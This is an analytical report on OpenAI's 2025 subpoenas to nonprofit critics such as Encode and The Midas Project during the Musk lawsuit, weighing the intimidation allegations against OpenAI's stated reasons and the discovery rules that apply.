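# The allegation that OpenAI's 2025 subpoenas aimed to intimidate nonprofit critics

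## The lawsuit, the restructuring and the bill behind the subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas, which are legally binding demands for documents or testimony, to at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it. Its lawyers issued them in the company's lawsuit with Elon Musk, to which the nonprofits were not parties. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode, and Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group The Midas Project, said OpenAI was using the case to intimidate its critics. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company wanted to know whether Encode was working with someone who had a competing commercial interest. Goldman (2025) reported both positions in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* on October 10, 2025, the day Calvin made his accusation public.

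The demands are connected to three older disputes. Musk's lawsuit gave OpenAI the legal power to make them. Most of the recipients had been campaigning against OpenAI's plan to change its corporate form, and Encode had also been working on a California AI safety bill that OpenAI wanted to soften.

### Musk v. Altman

Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, left its board in February 2018 and incorporated a rival, xAI, in March 2023. He sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a California state court in February 2024, withdrew that suit in June, and filed a new one in federal court in August. He gave roughly $44 million to what he understood to be a charity, and his central complaint is that its leaders then used it to build a business for themselves. By November 2024 he and his co-plaintiffs, who now included xAI, had brought 26 claims, ranging from fraud to antitrust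 violations, and had added Microsoft as a defendant.

That same month Musk asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that freezes matters until trial. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused it on March 4, 2025. In her *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), she briefly rejected the antitrust arguments, for which xAI had produced no investor declaration. She found the charitable claim harder to decide. Musk had no gift agreement, only emails about OpenAI's altruistic aims, and she called it "a toss-up" whether those emails created a charitable trust (a binding duty to use the money for a public purpose), which was not enough for an injunction. But she added that if a trust did exist, the public interest and the balance of fairness would both favor protecting it, and she offered an expedited trial in the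 fall of 2025. By July the trial date was March 2026.

Some commentators took those remarks as a sign that she thought the conversion was wrongful. *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*, a pseudonymous post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes this. The order supports the post's reading, because nearly everything she wrote in Musk's favor on this claim is conditional.

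On February 10, 2025, while the judge was still deliberating, Musk's lawyer sent OpenAI's board a letter of intent to buy the nonprofit's assets for $97.375 billion on behalf of xAI and a group of investors. The board unanimously rejected the offer four days later. *Federal judge denies Elon Musk's request to block OpenAI for-profit conversion* (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) reported that the judge thought the offer undermined Musk's claim that any transfer of the assets would do irreparable harm.

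It also gave OpenAI something to sue over. On April 9, 2025 the company filed counterclaims, which are claims that a defendant brings against the plaintiff in the same lawsuit. For the subpoenas they matter more than most of what Musk alleged, because they put his own conduct toward OpenAI at issue. OpenAI (2025) brought two of them, both against Musk and xAI:

- Unfair competition under California's Business and Professions Code. OpenAI alleged that the bid was a "sham." It was unfair because Musk meant it to hinder a competitor's fundraising and reorganization, and fraudulent because it misled the public into thinking he wanted to buy.
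- Tortious interference with prospective economic advantage, meaning wrongful disruption of business relationships that were likely to pay off. OpenAI named its relationships with investors, employees and customers. The wrongful act was again the bid.

In support, OpenAI pointed out that the letter came with no evidence of financing and that none of the investors had examined the business. It alleged that the price was a joke about a character in an Iain Banks novel. It also argued that a public offer of that size could distort any valuation of the nonprofit's stake that the planned reorganization might require.

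Beyond this narrow core, OpenAI alleged a much longer history of harassment. It said Musk had backed a six-month moratorium on advanced AI while quietly setting up xAI, demanded corporate records on a pretext, attacked OpenAI before his 200 million followers on X, dropped his first suit the day before a hearing, and pressed the attorneys general of California and Delaware to act. This history mattered legally because OpenAI sought an order against future misconduct as well as damages, and to get that order it had to show that Musk was likely to repeat such conduct.

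OpenAI did not mention Encode, The Midas Project or any other nonprofit critic in its counterclaims, but it referred to investors in the bid "who remain unidentified" and to a "carefully coordinated media campaign." If Musk had secretly paid a nonprofit to fight the reorganization, OpenAI could plausibly have called that part of the campaign, so questions about Musk's money follow fairly directly from what it pleaded. A group's correspondence about a state AI bill has much less to do with a sham takeover offer.

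Two rulings that summer affected how broad such questions could be. On July 29, 2025, the judge struck 16 of OpenAI's 55 affirmative defenses, according to Law360's *Some OpenAI Defenses Nixed In 'Over-Litigated' Musk Suit* (2025). One of the 16 was "unclean hands," the argument that a plaintiff's own misconduct should bar his claim, which evidence of covert funding could have supported. OpenAI then had to rely more on its counterclaims. Musk was trying to have those dismissed too, arguing that they attacked speech protected by the First Amendment, including his warnings to the attorneys general.

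On August 12 the judge let OpenAI's counterclaims proceed. Reuters' *Musk's bid to dismiss OpenAI's harassment claims denied in court* (2025) described the surviving claims broadly, as covering Musk's press statements, social media posts and legal claims as well as his bid. The legal press described them more narrowly. *Musk suffers setback in US suit against OpenAI, Microsoft over for-profit transition* (Swift, 2025) says the surviving complaint was about Musk publicizing the letter of intent. *Musk Must Mount Fight Against UCL Counterclaims In OpenAI Suit, Judge Says* (Mealey's, 2025) explains that it survived because his media statements about the bid were too far removed from courthouse advocacy for the privilege that protects litigants. If the broad description is right, OpenAI had a decent argument for asking who else took part in Musk's campaign, but if the narrow one is right, it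 had to tie each question back to the bid.

### The restructuring and its opponents

Since 2019 OpenAI had run its business through a "capped-profit" company controlled by the nonprofit's board. Investors could earn returns up to a fixed limit, and any excess went to the nonprofit. In late 2024 OpenAI proposed turning the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would swap its economic interest for shares. OpenAI said it needed the change because competitors could offer investors and staff ordinary equity, and because its recent investors had insisted on terms that let them withdraw commitments or take money back with interest if it did not simplify its structure. It denied that it was "converting" a charity, saying the nonprofit would continue to exist.

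The company's denial did not address either of the critics' two concerns. The first was that the nonprofit might give up its rights for less than they were worth. Because a charity holds its property for a public purpose, private investors would then gain value that should have served the public. The second was about control, which some critics thought the nonprofit should not sell at any price.

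Encode made the second argument in court. Sneha Revanur founded the group in 2020, when she was 15. By late 2024 it had more than 1,000 volunteers in 40 countries, though Goldman counted three full-time employees in October 2025. On December 27, 2024, it asked to file an amicus brief, a written argument from a non-party with an interest in the legal question. Encode's *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024) supported only the part of Musk's request that would have stopped the restructuring. Encode argued that the safety of advanced AI is a matter of public interest, which a court must consider before granting or refusing an injunction. It said the new structure would weaken safety, because Delaware law lets a public benefit corporation balance its mission against shareholders' financial interests, and its directors owe the public no duty that the public could enforce. It also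 argued that control over the development of artificial general intelligence, AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, is itself a charitable asset that no buyer could adequately pay for.

The second step had the most concrete support. In its charter, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building such a system first, and Encode asked how a company answerable to investors could keep that promise. Encode also quoted a 2022 message in which Altman wrote that the capped-profit structure let the board cancel all equity if safety required it. Encode (2024) announced the brief with statements of support from the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

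Musk's side consented to the filing, while OpenAI and Microsoft did not. Litigants often consent as a courtesy to a friendly amicus, so this is weak evidence of any closer tie. Encode also declared that no party's lawyer had written any of the brief and that nobody except Encode and its counsel had contributed money to prepare or submit it. Courts normally ask an amicus for this information, but it does not cover Encode's general funding, which Kwon later complained the group had not fully disclosed.

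*A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*, which draws on a review of the docket, reports that the court accepted the brief, along with one from Delaware's attorney general. Gonzalez Rogers did not mention Encode in her March ruling. In April, twelve former OpenAI employees offered a brief accusing the company of betraying the mission that had drawn them to it (Fortune, 2025). Gonzalez Rogers rejected it because it consisted of factual assertions that did not help her with the legal questions then before her.

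Most of the opposition took place outside the courtroom, and much of it consisted of appeals to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities and, unlike Musk, did not have to prove that anyone had made them a promise. Musk had asked California's attorney general for "relator" status, which would have let him sue in the state's name. The attorney general refused, and OpenAI reported the refusal to the court in its *Statement of Recent Decision* in April 2025. The same month, former OpenAI employees, academics and nonprofit groups urged both officials to stop the restructuring in an open letter, Not For Private Gain. The San Francisco Foundation, a grantmaker, organized a petition asking California's attorney general to protect OpenAI's charitable assets, and the campaign group Ekō ran another. The Midas Project worked on publicity, helping to compile The OpenAI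 Files, a collection of material on the company's governance and leadership published in June 2025. In August it organized the "Open Letter to OpenAI," whose signatories asked the company to explain how the new structure would affect its legal duties.

On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the business after all, though the business would still become a public benefit corporation. Musk's lawyers called this a "cosmetic restructuring." Many of the other critics also kept objecting, so the dispute was still going on when the subpoenas arrived. OpenAI did not complete the restructuring until October.

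### SB 53

Encode also clashed with OpenAI over California legislation. It had co-sponsored SB 1047, an AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside group that backs the bill and helps shape it and move it through the legislature. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, introduced a lighter bill, SB 53, in 2025, and Encode was again a sponsor.

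Under SB 53, large developers of the most advanced AI models must publish a framework describing how they manage serious risks, and a transparency report when they release or substantially modify such a model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state and share their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law also protects whistleblowers.

The timing matters to Calvin's accusation because a sheriff's deputy served him with OpenAI's subpoena in August 2025, while the sponsors were still negotiating the bill's text. Wiener had added the main transparency duties in July, the legislature passed the bill on September 13, and Newsom signed it on September 29. Calvin told Goldman that he kept quiet until after the signing because he did not want a fight between Encode and OpenAI to distract from the bill's merits. The overlap proves nothing about motive, since August was also a busy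 month in the Musk case, but it meant that Encode, with three full-time staff, had to deal with the subpoena and the bill at once.

### How a non-party subpoena works

Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side collects evidence from the other and from outsiders. In federal court, a party's lawyer can sign a subpoena and have it served on an outsider without asking a judge. A judge sees it only if somebody objects and one side takes the dispute to court. So we can't tell from the fact that a subpoena was served whether a court would have approved its contents.

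Crushendo's *Rule 26*, a study edition of the federal rule on the scope of discovery, gives the basic limit on what the lawyer may ask for: the material must be relevant to a party's claim or defense and "proportional to the needs of the case." Proportionality depends on factors such as the importance of the issues, the money at stake and each side's access to the information. The test also covers requests to people and groups outside the lawsuit. In *Morrison v. Hale et al*, a federal court cited an earlier California ruling that the same relevance standard restricts subpoenas for documents.

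*Rule 45* of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure gives non-parties some further protection. A court must cancel or narrow a subpoena that allows too little time, imposes an undue burden or demands privileged material. Advocacy groups can invoke associational privilege, the First Amendment protection against forced disclosure of a group's members, donors or internal communications. A subpoena can require a recipient to hand over documents only within 100 miles of where that person lives, works or regularly does business, according to the rule's text as published by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois.

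Lawyers who defend non-parties often argue that the other side could get the same information from someone closer to the case, and the law firm Troutman recommends this tactic in *Does Rule 45 Protect Nonparties From Undue Burden?* The argument fits these subpoenas well because Musk was a party, and OpenAI could demand records of his payments and messages to nonprofits from him directly. OpenAI's best answer would be that if Musk was hiding his role, he might have paid through intermediaries or left out records, and the recipients' own records were a way to check.

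According to Potter Anderson's *The Basics of Responding to Third-Party Subpoenas in Federal Court*, a recipient who does not want to comply can send written objections, file a motion to quash (a request that a judge cancel or narrow the subpoena), or ask for a protective order. A recipient who ignores the subpoena risks being held in contempt. When the subpoena demands documents, a written objection is usually the cheapest option. If the recipient objects in time, normally within 14 days, it need not produce the disputed documents unless the party that sent the subpoena files a motion to compel and wins. Even then, the judge must protect the non-party from significant expense.

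A court can penalize lawyers who fail to take reasonable steps to avoid burdening a non-party, but in practice someone has to take the matter to court, which costs more than sending a letter of objection. If the recipient objects and the sender doesn't pursue the demand, no judge decides whether it was proper.

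## What the subpoenas demanded, who received them and how they ended

Encode objected to its subpoena, OpenAI let the matter drop, and neither side has pointed to a ruling on whether the company was entitled to what it requested. The main evidence is therefore the wording of the requests and what OpenAI did after sending them.

### The recipients

Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, counted at least seven nonprofits that had disclosed subpoenas by October 20, 2025. OpenAI also subpoenaed Calvin, Johnston and Max Tegmark individually, bringing the total to at least ten subpoenas. Tegmark is the president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI. Krietzberg (2025), in *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield*, dates both of Encode's subpoenas to early August. In the table, "by October 20" refers to the date of Field's article.

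| Nonprofit | Date of the subpoena | Person also subpoenaed | Amicus brief in Musk's lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encode | Early August 2025 | Nathan Calvin, early August | Yes, December 2024 |
| The Midas Project | August 19 (first attempt to deliver it) | Tyler Johnston, August 19 | No |
| Future of Life Institute | October 2 | Max Tegmark, August | Not established |
| San Francisco Foundation | By October 20 | None reported | Not established |
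| Ekō | By October 20 | None reported | No |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology | By October 20 | None reported | No |
| Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity | By October 20 | None reported | Not established |

Encode is the only one of the seven known to have taken part in the lawsuit. Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI, wrote in a thread that Legal Advocates, The Midas Project and Ekō had filed no amicus brief. The blogger thezvi reproduced the thread in *OpenAI #15*. Page was hardly neutral, since he had worked with several of the recipients on the Not For Private Gain letter, but anyone could have checked his claim against the court's docket.

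These groups had all campaigned against the restructuring. Encode and Legal Advocates both worked on Not For Private Gain, and Encode also worked on The Midas Project's Open Letter to OpenAI.

### The nine requests to Calvin

The subpoena to Calvin is the best one to examine because Kwon published its requests for production, the numbered descriptions of the documents to hand over. The demand had looked narrower in September, when the San Francisco Standard, as quoted by thezvi, reported that OpenAI wanted documents on Musk's part in founding Encode and on the group's communications with Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. On October 10, Calvin said that OpenAI had also asked for his private messages about SB 53, and the list Kwon posted the same day confirmed this.

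Kwon posted the requests without the definitions and instructions that normally accompany them. Lawyers often put a date range there, so the list doesn't show how far back Calvin would have had to search. It is also unclear whether the subpoena to Encode was as broad, since Calvin described it as asking about funders and contact with Musk.

Four of the nine requests concern only Musk or a takeover of OpenAI. OpenAI asked for documents on any part Musk had in forming Encode (request 1), any donation, loan or investment from him (request 4), his involvement in the Open Letter to OpenAI (request 8), and the February 2025 letter of intent or any other bid for OpenAI (request 9). In several places it also asked about people acting for Musk, naming Jared Birchall, who manages his money, and Shivon Zilis, an executive at his company Neuralink and a former OpenAI director.

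These four requests are mostly easy to defend. A group that had never dealt with Musk could answer them in a sentence or two, and Calvin says Encode never had. Even thezvi, who is scathing about most of the list, did not fault the request about donations. Request 1 is a little odd, since Encode is about three years older than xAI. Request 8 shows how closely OpenAI's lawyers were following the campaign, since the open letter came out in the same month as the subpoena.

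James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that it was "really hard" to see how secret payments from Musk to nonprofits would be relevant to the lawsuit at all. That seems too strong given OpenAI's counterclaims, but his doubt is more convincing for these particular groups, whose links to Musk were speculative.

Requests 2 and 3 cover Musk and add Meta, Zuckerberg and the Future of Life Institute. In request 2, OpenAI asked for documents on any involvement the four had in Encode's advocacy, lobbying or public statements about OpenAI or the lawsuit. In request 3, it asked for every communication with any of them on those subjects.

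thezvi could not see why Meta was on the list. The reason became public on August 21, when OpenAI told the court that Musk had approached Zuckerberg about financing the takeover, as Fortune (2025) reported. Neither Zuckerberg nor Meta signed the letter of intent, but a question about Meta did at least have something to do with the bid. The Future of Life Institute is harder to account for on that basis. Its staff and Encode's had ordinary reasons to discuss OpenAI with each other, and under request 3 Calvin would have had to hand over those conversations even if Musk never came up in them.

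The other three requests have no such limit. A document could fall within them without any connection to Musk, Meta or the bid.

In request 5, OpenAI asked for all of Encode's funding sources, including each contributor's name and the amount and date of each contribution. It limited the request to "documents sufficient to show" the funding, wording lawyers use when a donor list is enough and the recipient doesn't have to produce every email about every grant. But a donor list is exactly what associational privilege exists to protect, and request 4 already covered money that Musk had given "directly or indirectly." The chance that Musk paid through an unknown intermediary is a weak reason to ask for every name, because it would justify demanding any critic's donor list.

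Request 6 was for all documents on OpenAI's governance or structure and any possible change to it. Calvin's files would have held Encode's own material about OpenAI, such as drafts, strategy notes and messages to allies, so thezvi's objection that OpenAI already has its own governance records slightly misses the point. The request covered a large part of Encode's work, because the group had spent months opposing the restructuring. Encode was not around in 2015 to hear what OpenAI's founders promised Musk, so its files were unlikely to help a court decide whether they had broken a promise to him.

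Calvin complained most about request 7, which sought "All Documents and Communications concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI," "including" documents on any involvement by Musk or his associates in Encode's work on the bill. The word "including" introduces an example and doesn't narrow the request. An email from Calvin to a legislator's office about the wording of a whistleblower clause would have been covered even if it mentioned neither Musk nor OpenAI. Calvin said the demand extended to his texts and emails with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees, and he was right about what the wording covered.

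Kwon replied that "all" is standard language, which the lawyers on each side then negotiate down, and that critics were fixating on one word. But that word doesn't make request 7 broad. Request 8 also starts with "all documents", yet it is narrow because it asks only for those about Musk's involvement in the open letter. OpenAI could have likewise limited request 7 to Musk's involvement in SB 53. Request 2 already covered any involvement Musk had in Encode's lobbying about OpenAI, so most of what request 7 added had nothing to do with him.

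thezvi thought a judge would not have enforced the requests for all funders, all governance documents and all SB 53 documents, citing *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* among other precedents in an analysis the post describes as amateur and made with help from OpenAI's GPT-5. In that 2010 case, the federal appeals court for California and its neighbors set a stricter test than ordinary relevance. Once a group shows that disclosure would probably chill its political activity, the other side must show that the information is highly relevant and unavailable elsewhere, and must tailor its request carefully. OpenAI would have had difficulty justifying the three requests under that test. But among campaign messages, the court protected only private, internal ones about strategy, so Calvin would have had a stronger claim to protection for notes to his colleagues than for emails to legislators.

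### What OpenAI asked the other groups

Kwon also published the subpoena to Johnston. According to thezvi, it was mostly similar to Calvin's. OpenAI again combined narrow requests about Musk and Meta with demands for all of the group's funding sources and for everything on OpenAI's governance and structure. It also asked for documents on any potential investment in OpenAI by a for-profit entity. Johnston said The Midas Project received an identical subpoena.

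The governance request covered unusually sensitive material for The Midas Project. The OpenAI Files drew on confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees, and the group held private information about people who had signed the open letter, which gathered more than 10,000 signatures. Johnston said OpenAI had in effect asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public he had spoken to about the restructuring. That description is fair, since the request covered all communications on the subject.

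Kwon pointed out that OpenAI had not mentioned SB 53 in Johnston's subpoena. This shows that the bill did not link all the subpoenas, but it proves little about the request to Calvin, because Encode sponsored SB 53 while The Midas Project campaigned on the restructuring. OpenAI appears to have adapted its questions to each group's work. Field writes that OpenAI reportedly asked Legal Advocates for all documents on two other California bills, and Page named the same two. One was AB 501, which might have barred OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit and so overlapped with the subject of Musk's lawsuit. The other was SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed more than four months before Musk made his offer for OpenAI's assets. OpenAI therefore seems to have questioned at least two of the groups about their lobbying, on three bills in total.

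Less is known about what OpenAI demanded from the other recipients. Judith Bell, the San Francisco Foundation's chief impact officer, told Field that OpenAI had asked a few specific questions about Musk, Zuckerberg and Meta, and had also requested everything the foundation held on OpenAI's structure and governance. She called it a "fishing expedition" into the foundation's strategy. She said the foundation had told OpenAI's representatives at a meeting months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk, financial or otherwise. Anthony Aguirre, cofounder and executive director of the Future of Life Institute, said the subpoenas there were "quite broad," like those to Encode and others. Page wrote that OpenAI had asked all four groups he knew about for their funders and their documents on OpenAI's governance.

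### How the subpoenas arrived

A sheriff's deputy brought Calvin's subpoena to his home on a Tuesday evening, as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. Calvin presented the visit as part of the intimidation. He also told Field he was so surprised that he fist-bumped the deputy and wished him a good night.

Kwon answered that OpenAI's outside law firm had used its usual vendor and that deputies quite often work part-time as process servers, delivering legal papers. He added that someone had telephoned Calvin beforehand to arrange a time, so the visit should not have surprised him. Kwon's account of the call was secondhand, and it conflicts with Calvin's memory of being surprised, unless Calvin took the call without understanding who would come or why. Kwon's point about deputies is reasonable. Under the federal rules, any adult who is not a party to the case may deliver a subpoena, so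 a deputy at the door did not mean that the sheriff or a court had taken OpenAI's side, though it may feel that way to someone served at dinner.

Johnston was traveling in California at 7:07 p.m. on August 19 when his roommate in Oklahoma texted him that a man was knocking with legal documents. The man worked for a local firm called Smoking Gun Investigations, whose website displayed a smoking pistol. Johnston eventually received the two subpoenas, each 15 pages long, by email. He later wrote that he "got a knock at my door," although he was away at the time.

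A party can have an ordinary legal reason to subpoena both an organization and a person who works there. An organization must produce the documents it controls, which may not include messages on an employee's own phone. Johnston was The Midas Project's only employee, so the subpoena to him personally probably added little except his private messages.

### The discovery orders of August 2025

Calvin also wrote that a magistrate judge had chastised OpenAI for its conduct in discovery. The dispute was over whether Meta had to hand over its records of Musk's takeover bid.

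The court had divided the case into phases, and on July 9 it held that discovery about the bid was relevant to phase 1 because the bid might be inconsistent with Musk's own theories of liability. Musk was arguing that a charity's assets must stay out of private hands, but he had tried to buy them. OpenAI had already subpoenaed Meta on June 18, and Meta had objected on July 2. After four rounds of talks, OpenAI asked the court to order Meta to comply, Quartz reported. OpenAI wanted Meta's internal communications, its discussions with other bidders and its contacts with Musk.

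Meta replied that OpenAI should get the documents from Musk instead of from a non-party. On August 26 Musk's lawyers told the court that he and xAI had already handed over documents about the bid and objected to OpenAI's "expansive discovery," according to NDTV.

Koenig (2025), in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*, reported on August 29 that the magistrate judge had blocked OpenAI from further discovery into the offer and that questions about it, and about any role Meta or Zuckerberg played, would have to wait. Field quotes the court's explanation that it was reconsidering its earlier decision after seeing how much discovery OpenAI was "attempting to drive through this opening."

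That rebuke concerned overreach in the same lawsuit and the same month, but neither Koenig nor Field reports that the judge mentioned Encode or any other nonprofit. The judge referred to "potential discovery" as well as discovery already under way, which could conceivably have included the subpoenas to the groups, but the judge was deciding a dispute about Musk and Meta. Calvin was fairly careful, writing that the judge had chastised OpenAI "more broadly," while thezvi was less careful and told Kwon that the judge had admonished OpenAI for the kind of inquiry it made into Encode.

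The August ruling put discovery into the bid on hold, so in practice OpenAI would have had a harder time persuading the same judge to enforce request 9, or the parts of requests 2 and 3 about Meta, against the nonprofits.

### Objections, and then silence

Encode told OpenAI in a formal response that it would not turn over any documents, because Musk does not fund it. "They have not said anything since," Calvin told Goldman in October. In his thread, he described an objection to handing over his private communications and said OpenAI never replied to it.

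Kwon's account seems to differ. He wrote that OpenAI's lawyers and Calvin's had dealt with each other and that the exchanges were civil and professional. He said Calvin's lawyer denied having some of the materials and refused to respond to other requests, and that discovery had since closed, "and that's that." Both accounts can be true if the lawyers talked before or while Encode objected and OpenAI then went quiet. They agree that Encode refused and that OpenAI did not get the documents. Kwon complained that most of the company's questions remained unanswered.

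Neither of them mentioned a motion to compel or to quash. Encode's objection had already suspended the demand, so OpenAI would have had to ask a judge to enforce it. Kwon said that discovery had ended with the questions unanswered, which suggests that the company never did. With Meta, by contrast, it had gone to court after four rounds of talks.

There are innocent explanations for the difference. Meta was more likely to have useful records, and after the August ruling a motion against a small nonprofit was unlikely to succeed. Still, if OpenAI badly wanted to know whether Musk was paying Encode, it could have dropped its requests for all governance and SB 53 documents and asked a judge to enforce only the few requests about his money.

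Johnston found a lawyer and learned that he did not have to produce everything OpenAI had asked for. As of October 20 he had avoided doing so "for now," Field writes. How the demands to the other five groups ended is less clear. The Future of Life Institute's case is the strangest. OpenAI subpoenaed the institute on October 2, more than a month after the magistrate judge had postponed discovery into the bid. Kwon announced that discovery had closed on October 10, when the institute would normally have had six days left to object.

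## OpenAI's explanation and the evidence about its purpose

Calvin wrote that he believed OpenAI had used the Musk lawsuit as a pretext "to intimidate their critics and imply that Elon is behind all of them." This accuses OpenAI of two different aims, intimidating its critics and discrediting them. A company that only wanted the public to think Musk was paying its critics would not need to frighten anyone or receive any documents.

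In the thread, which thezvi reproduced, Calvin also said that OpenAI had sent a subpoena to Encode's corporate address asking about its funders and any contact with Musk. If the company had stopped there, he conceded, "maybe you could argue it was in good faith." He based his claim of bad faith on a second subpoena, sent to him personally, and above all on its request for his SB 53 messages while the legislature was still debating the bill.

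Johnston was less sure what OpenAI wanted. He wrote that it may have hoped to "map out who they needed to buy off" or to overwhelm his group with paperwork in the weeks before the attorneys general decided whether to approve the restructuring. He said the tactic might have worked on him if he had been a little less experienced. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reports that at least seven nonprofits called the demands overly broad and said they appeared to be a form of legal intimidation. But Calvin and Johnston inferred OpenAI's purpose from what it asked for and whom it asked, and neither offered an internal document or a witness from inside the company.

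### OpenAI's account and the replies to it

The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* reports that Ann O'Leary, an attorney for OpenAI, explained the subpoenas to the San Francisco Standard in September 2025. She said the main goal was "transparency in terms of who funded these organizations" and whether their backers held equity in OpenAI's competitors. She complained that the groups continued to "duck, dodge, bob, and weave" on the subject. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gets Conspiracy-Brained, Subpoenas Nonprofits*, which draws on the same newspaper report, an OpenAI representative also suggested on a call with nonprofits opposed to the restructuring that they were "funded by our competitors."

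The purpose O'Leary described is broader than the lawsuit. It would cover a donor with shares in any rival AI company, but OpenAI had brought its counterclaims only against Musk and xAI. Page argued that nobody has a general legal right to know who funds their critics. He accepted that the counterclaims gave OpenAI a right to ask outsiders about Musk's alleged harassment, as long as the requests were well-founded and narrowly tailored. This is a fair account of OpenAI's rights, which did not cover all the information O'Leary sought.

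Kwon gave a fuller defense on October 10 in reply to Calvin. He wrote that Encode was one of the first outside groups to file an amicus brief supporting Musk, and that it had not fully disclosed its funding. He said a safety organization siding with Musk raised "legitimate questions about what is going on."

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an AI alignment researcher at MIT, called this reasoning ridiculous because most people in AI safety were skeptical of the restructuring. He seems right. Encode's brief was about safety and the nonprofit's control of OpenAI, which an AI safety group would care about whoever its donors were, so its position was poor evidence of a hidden sponsor.

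Kwon next argued that a group that inserts itself into active litigation is "subject to standard legal processes," and that a subpoena about its involvement and funding is routine. Page replied that filing an amicus brief does not make a group a party to the case, that nonprofits file amicus briefs all the time on questions with policy implications, and that it is "HIGHLY unusual" to subpoena them for it. He added that Delaware's attorney general had also filed one, so he expected she would be subpoenaed too.

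Page overstated his case when he said that OpenAI had only to read Encode's brief to learn who was funding Encode's effort in the case. Encode's declaration covered only the funding of the brief itself, and a secret donor could have paid the group's salaries without paying for the brief. This supports OpenAI only on the questions about money.

Kwon also said that groups without relevant information "can simply respond that way." Encode could respond that way to the questions about Musk, but not to the request for everything on a bill it had sponsored.

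Kwon's first post did not explain Johnston's case, since The Midas Project had filed nothing in the lawsuit. In a follow-up post, Kwon wrote that after Musk sued, several organizations, some of them "suddenly newly formed like the Midas Project," had run campaigns backing Musk's opposition to the restructuring, and that this raised questions about funding and coordination. Kwon had first argued that Encode invited scrutiny by going to court. Under his broader justification, agreeing with Musk in public was enough, so OpenAI could have subpoenaed almost anyone who campaigned against the restructuring.

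In the follow-up post, Kwon also defended the word "all" as an opening position for negotiation. He doesn't say that OpenAI offered to drop or narrow anything after Encode objected, though one would expect such an offer if it had planned to negotiate.

### The letter to Newsom

Kwon also argued that the subpoenas had nothing to do with regulation. "We did not oppose SB53," he wrote, saying the company had only commented on how to harmonize it with other standards.

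OpenAI had made its main comment on the bill in a letter to Governor Newsom's office while the bill was still being negotiated. Goldman reported that OpenAI urged California to treat a company as compliant if it had already signed a safety agreement with a U.S. federal agency or joined an international framework such as the EU's AI Code of Practice. Calvin said this would have gutted the bill.

Kwon's own post supports Calvin's account. As evidence of good faith, Kwon mentioned that OpenAI was among the first to sign the EU code and one of the few developers to test models with the U.S. government's AI center. OpenAI therefore appears to have already qualified for the exemption it was requesting. One can reasonably argue that a company bound by one set of safety rules shouldn't have to follow a second set that duplicates it, but a testing agreement with a federal agency doesn't duplicate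 SB 53, because it need not require a company to publish a safety framework or protect whistleblowers. Kwon's denial is accurate only in the sense that OpenAI asked for amendments and not for the bill's defeat.

After Newsom signed the bill, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote on LinkedIn that the company had "worked to improve" it. Calvin told Goldman that this post was one of his reasons for going public.

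The letter shows that OpenAI had a commercial reason to be curious about Encode's lobbying, but not that this curiosity led to the subpoena. There is better evidence of that elsewhere in Kwon's first post, where he wrote that OpenAI had been asking "for some time" who was funding Encode's work on both the lawsuit and SB 53. This is hard to reconcile with his statement in the same post that the matter was not about SB 53. At the least, OpenAI wanted to know who was behind the bill and did not include the request by accident.

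### How good was the case for suspecting Musk?

OpenAI had reason to think that Musk was working against it through other people. He had assembled a group of investors for the February 2025 bid and approached Zuckerberg about financing it. The best evidence of a link between Musk and the subpoena recipients concerns the Future of Life Institute. Musk gave the institute at least $10 million, and it organized the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in advanced AI development, a pause that OpenAI complains about in its counterclaims. OpenAI's lawyers would have been careless not to ask the institute about Musk.

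But Musk made his last gift in 2021, two years before he incorporated xAI and three years before he first sued OpenAI. The money is a reason to ask whether the relationship continued, but it is not evidence that he paid for a campaign against a restructuring that OpenAI proposed in late 2024. It is an even weaker reason to question Encode, whose only connection to Musk on this theory would be that it talked to a group he once funded.

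The Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI) looked suspicious for a different reason: its backing was obscure. Neither The Decoder nor Gizmodo identifies its funders, and OpenAI called its chair, a New York LSAT instructor named Jeffrey Gardner, a "prop" used to hide an opponent's true identity. Because CANI was fighting OpenAI's restructuring, it was sensible to ask who funded it. But OpenAI produced a bad clue, which was that Gardner lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The owners, an elderly couple, told the San Francisco Standard that they had named the company after the street's former name and that Musk knew nothing about it.

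For the other groups there was less to go on, and OpenAI had several signs pointing the other way:

- The San Francisco Foundation had already told OpenAI that it had no relationship with Musk.
- Ekō had already denied in writing that Musk funded it.
- The Midas Project's tax filing showed income of less than $75,000 for the previous year. Johnston told Field that if Musk was the donor, "he'd have to be very thrifty about it."
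- Encode, Legal Advocates, The Midas Project and Ekō had all publicly criticized Musk, according to Page.

This evidence is not conclusive. A group that was secretly taking Musk's money would also deny it, so it could still be rational to subpoena a group after a denial. But the denial makes it harder to defend a subpoena that goes far beyond checking whether it is true.

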